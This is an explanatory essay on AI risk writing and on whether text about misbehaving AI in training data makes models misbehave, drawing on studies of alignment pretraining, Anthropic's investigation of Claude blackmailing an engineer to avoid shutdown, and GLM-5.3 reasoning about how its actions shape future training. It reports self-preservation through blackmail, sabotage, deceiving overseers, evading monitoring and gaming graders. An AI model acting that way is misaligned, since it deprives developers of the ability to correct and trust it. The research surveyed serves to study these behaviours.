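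By September 2026 the idea of a race also limited how much people who wanted to slow down thought they could. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace their work, and that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. But Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, or else China would pull ahead. The former Trump official David Sacks promoted the argument that slowing down at all would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant and would follow through.

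### Distraction and self-interest

Critics suspected that the executives had other motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, and found it suspicious that the warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that such warnings advertise the product, because they imply that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as work emails. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated.

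Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that writing about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In general, people worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe.

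This is good evidence that one fear does not simply displace the other, at least after people read a few headlines. It does not refute Lennard's argument, which was about what powerful people choose to deal with. A legislator who worries about both extinction and data centres may still have time to hold a hearing on only one of them.

It is also unclear how much warnings of extinction move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that these warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that messages about nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raised concern more. Less than a year later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that spread widely online, and members of Congress were soon urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI. It is too early to know whether this activity will be sustained.

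Coxon replied to the charge of self-interest in his warning, writing that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Some evidence supports him. Lennard herself noted that AI shares had fallen during the alarm, whereas a sales pitch would be expected to raise them, and Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do. But Berkowitz suggested that promising restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and it is easy to make such a promise before anyone has to keep it.

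Serazio accepts that the risks can be real even if the warnings are profitable. This seems right, so the executives' motives are weak evidence about whether the warnings are true. Bostrom, for example, made his argument before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Motives matter more for predicting what the companies will do next, because a company that wanted only publicity would keep issuing warnings but avoid any sacrifice. Sacks's dare, though hostile, was a reasonable test of those motives.

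### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the companies slow down and no catastrophe happens. From the same events, people who believed the warnings will conclude that the warnings worked, and people who thought the warnings were hype will conclude that there was never any danger.

Something similar happened with the year 2000 problem. Companies and governments spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. The best evidence on whether they had came from comparing countries. Some that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

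AI offers fewer comparisons of this kind. The leading developers have all heard the same warnings, so there is no obvious group that went without them. The state laws also apply to practically every major developer in the world, as Crowell & Moring points out, because people in those states can use its models. A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, because it would seem to prove the warnings right even if they had helped cause it by drawing more companies into the field.

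Near misses could be more informative. If a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory and a monitor stopped it, engineers would have evidence both that the danger was real and that the precaution worked. California will start publishing anonymised information about critical safety incidents in 2027. But according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer that loses control of a model without anyone getting hurt may not have to report it. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The public reports will therefore probably leave out many of the incidents that could best help people tell a useful warning from a false alarm.

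## How AI risk writing reaches models through training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes papers about deceptive AI, news reports about those papers and plot summaries of films about computers that kill people. AI risk writing could therefore change how AI behaves even if it doesn't persuade any officials or executives.

### Turner's hypothesis

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge mass of text, and after each attempt the training process slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, selected set of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document but has no settled character. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant,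 usually with examples of good conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

A base model given the opening of a story about a computer facing shutdown will tend to continue it as such stories usually go. After post-training, the model mostly plays one character, an AI assistant, and its training text contained a great deal about how AIs behave. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model which learns to predict text about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that goes against what developers intend, such as deception or resisting shutdown.

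An AI learns directly from text about AI, so the text can affect it without anyone else believing it, whereas Merton's bank failed only because depositors believed the rumour. Turner wanted developers to test the hypothesis and, if it held up, change what they trained on. He did not want people to stop writing about the danger. He has called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

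### An experiment on small models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or that portrayed intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000 unfavourably, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other AI models had written in forms such as research papers, news articles and stories. In one set, AIs misbehaved when the stakes were high, and in the other they behaved well.

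The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its successor. The model can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out another 1,503, drawn from a textbook on AI safety, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

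| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions the documents covered | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

The misalignment documents raised the rate by only six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so even the 51% does not necessarily reflect a settled preference for misbehaving. The ordinary text may already have contained so much about dangerous AI that adding more made little difference.

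Filtering is better evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because it lowered the rate on both sets of questions. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the comparison can't establish that the unfavourable discussion had raised the rate. The clearest result is that the alignment documents lowered the rate, including on the held-out questions.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, after which the model trained with extra misalignment documents chose misaligned answers less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. But when they added the misalignment documents only near the end of base training, the increase in misaligned answers persisted after post-training. The benefit of the alignment documents also persisted. When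 instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with extra alignment documents gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Each training run was expensive, so the researchers ran each condition only once and could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. A model might learn that the answer in which the AI sounds cooperative is usually right, but still behave badly when given a task and access to a computer.

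### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026 a team at OpenAI tested the documents on a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model. The team trained one on about 340 million tokens of the alignment documents, another on the same amount of the misalignment documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it could not mask the documents' effect.

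The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. The team then tried tests that looked less like the documents. In chat, the two versions with extra documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the version without any. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps and may have a chance to cheat or falsify a log, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

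These results count against a simple version of Turner's hypothesis. The effect faded as the tests moved away from the documents, even without any safety training. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, even the version trained on stories of misbehaving AIs did substantially better than the version with no extra documents. The team had no good explanation, but guessed that training on documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs makes alignment more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily later. They also suggested that the documents might only have made the models better at detecting a test.

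However, all three versions had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, including whatever it contains about evil computers. The experiment therefore shows that adding more such text did little harm, but not what would happen with less of it. The team also tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Why Claude blackmailed

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude Opus 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a later Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behavior. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded it by accident. Claude might have learned it from other parts of post-training, such as practice at difficult tasks. Or the safety training might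 have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act.

They favour the explanation that the safety training left a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, whereas the blackmail scenario gave the model tools and let it act on its own. They also ran further reinforcement learning on a smaller model and found that misaligned behaviour became less common. Under the other two explanations, it should have become more common. This is good evidence against an accidental reward in the safety training. It is weaker evidence against the other explanation, because they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness and so left out most of the training that might have caused the misalignment.

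In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that another name takes it further from the character that safety training taught it to play.

They then trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

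Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov and colleagues write more cautiously that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They did not test this by removing the science fiction from its training data.

Training on good stories reduced misaligned behaviour, but that doesn't prove bad stories caused it, because other training data worked too. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, and this reduced misaligned behaviour to roughly zero with only 3 million tokens. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training also helped, even though the model had no use for the tools. A lack of tool descriptions is not a plausible explanation for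 Claude's blackmail, so the success of a remedy doesn't establish the cause.

A model does not need stories about AI to learn blackmail. In a sample of its reasoning, a model that chose blackmail wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that a shutdown would prevent it from doing so. People in fiction and throughout recorded history have reasoned this way about their own jobs and lives. The model may have learned from stories about evil AI that an AI in particular would reason this way. A developer could test this by pretraining a large model without those stories and measuring how often it resorts to blackmail, but the experiment would be expensive.

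### The case for continuing to publish

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already answered readers who feared that its scenario would help bring about the misalignment it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* first argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about Claude's habit of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

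The later experiments support this argument only in part. OpenAI's results fit the argument well, including the group's prediction that reasoning practice would come to matter more than text. The small models are a counterexample, since their differences partly persisted after post-training. Claude is a harder case because, if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the gap, post-training outweighs pretraining only in the kinds of situation it covers, and developers cannot cover every kind in advance.

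The group's second argument is that any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of training text. This seems right for most writing. Tice and colleagues added more than five billion tokens about misbehaving AIs and saw a change of only six points. But a famous scenario adds more text than its own length suggests, because journalists summarise it, critics answer it and researchers turn it into test questions. The group also concedes that a future AI might identify with the AI in the group's story if the story proved eerily accurate.

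The group also argues that developers can filter the text they train on, which is far more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the subject, and that if bad stories make models worse, good stories should make them better. The evidence that good stories help is stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm, though OpenAI found little benefit outside questions like those in the documents. The group does not mention a drawback of filtering. A model that knows nothing about deceptive AI would be little help to researchers trying to prevent it.

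The experiments give risk writers little reason to stop publishing. The possible harm from one more article is tiny, and developers can offset it. Officials and engineers also can't prepare for a danger that nobody has described to them.

### Whether models interpret what they read

Even if AI risk writing changes models, this would be a double hermeneutic only if the models took up its concepts, as the labourer took up the concept of deference. Giddens could easily exclude proteins because they have no concepts, mutual knowledge or accounts of themselves, but language models are harder to exclude on each of these grounds.

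Models produce accounts of themselves, and some of these return to the training data. AI models wrote the synthetic documents about AI in the experiments above, and Claude revised the advice that Anthropic used to train it. But people decide which of these accounts go into training, and the model that learns from an account is often a successor to the one that wrote it. A model's account of itself therefore affects it less directly than the labourer's opinions about class affect him. Old behaviour may also persist by other routes. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the standards developers set for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones.

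It is also unclear whether these accounts are about the model in the way that a person's account is about herself. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Similarly, a labourer might pass an examination on class deference without connecting it to his own habit of tipping his cap.

Mutual knowledge is easier to grant, at least as competence. A current model can explain why one labourer touches his cap and another keeps his hands in his pockets, and like most people it can do so without a list of the rules. The blackmail research suggests that an observer may also need mutual knowledge to say what a model is doing, as Giddens held for people. Claude was playing a villain if it took the scenario to be a story, but threatening someone if it took the scenario to be real. The emails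 would be identical either way, just as a forgotten greeting looks the same as a refused one, so Kutasov and colleagues had to form a view of how the model understood its situation before they could explain what it did. They may speak of the model's understanding only for convenience, but they don't offer a description that avoids it.

A remaining question is whether models act on concepts or merely copy patterns in text. Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) calls them "word- and story-prediction machines", and Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AIs that want to survive reveal more about people than about language models. On this reading, a model that blackmails an engineer is producing the most likely continuation of the story.

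Some of the evidence fits copying well. The effect is strong on similar questions and absent in agentic tests, as one would expect if a model had learned what certain answers look like. Training data can also influence a model without conveying a concept. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that one model can pass on a trait to another, such as violent tendencies or a fondness for owls, through training data that never mentions it. A labourer could not learn about deference from a pamphlet that left it out. If a model can acquire a trait this way, a change in its behaviour after reading about misalignment does not show that it took up the concept.

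Other results are hard to explain as copying, unless copying is defined very broadly. In an interview with Qureshi in mid-2026, the AI researcher Owain Evans described a model that learned a set of preferences, such as a favourite composer. The model worked out that they belonged to Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. Each preference was harmless on its own, so the model must have combined them into an idea of a person and then applied that idea to itself. Anthropic's experiments also suggest more than copying. Training on examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. Training on advice to users about their dilemmas also improved how the model handled its own. A defender of the copying view can answer that explanations contain more patterns to copy, but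 those patterns would have to be general enough to carry over from advising a person to acting alone, and patterns that general function much like concepts.

The most suggestive case is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe behaviour they found while reviewing routine tests for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI. In its written reasoning, the model occasionally considered that its present actions might become training material and shape later models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or otherwise prompt the model to think about it. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers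 wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those.

This looks much like an agent using a theory about itself to guide its conduct. It is less clear that the theory came from AI risk writing, although that writing has discussed this possibility for years. Højmark and Newman guess instead that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models get more reward by working out what their graders want. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examine this wider tendency, which they call metagaming, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Models can also misjudge what their graders want. In an example from OpenAI, a model may correctly recognise an alignment test yet conclude that it will be rewarded for obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. The mistake fits Giddens's expectation that people will take up concepts in ways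 their authors never intended. Plausibly, the model learned words such as "reinforce" from text and learned from its rewards that using them helped.

None of this settles whether models understand anything as people do, but Giddens's thesis may not require that, since he took much of mutual knowledge to be tacit. "Double" in rule D1 refers to two things. The first is the two layers of interpretation, which are plausibly present already, because researchers who want to explain a model's conduct have to ask how it interpreted its situation. The second is the movement of concepts, here from AI risk writing into the conduct of models. It has much weaker support, mostly from small models answering two-option questions. Where models have only absorbed a pattern, the process is closer to Hacking's looping effects, as when a diagnosis changes a child only through how the school responds to it.

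Developers correspond to the school, and the effect of AI risk writing on them is easy to document. Tice and colleagues credit Turner's essay with inspiring much of their experiment, OpenAI's team set out to test the hypothesis on a larger model, and Anthropic now uses its new training methods on every Claude model it releases. These people read a description of how AI might go wrong and changed how they build it. This is an ordinary double hermeneutic among people, regardless of how the stories affect the models.
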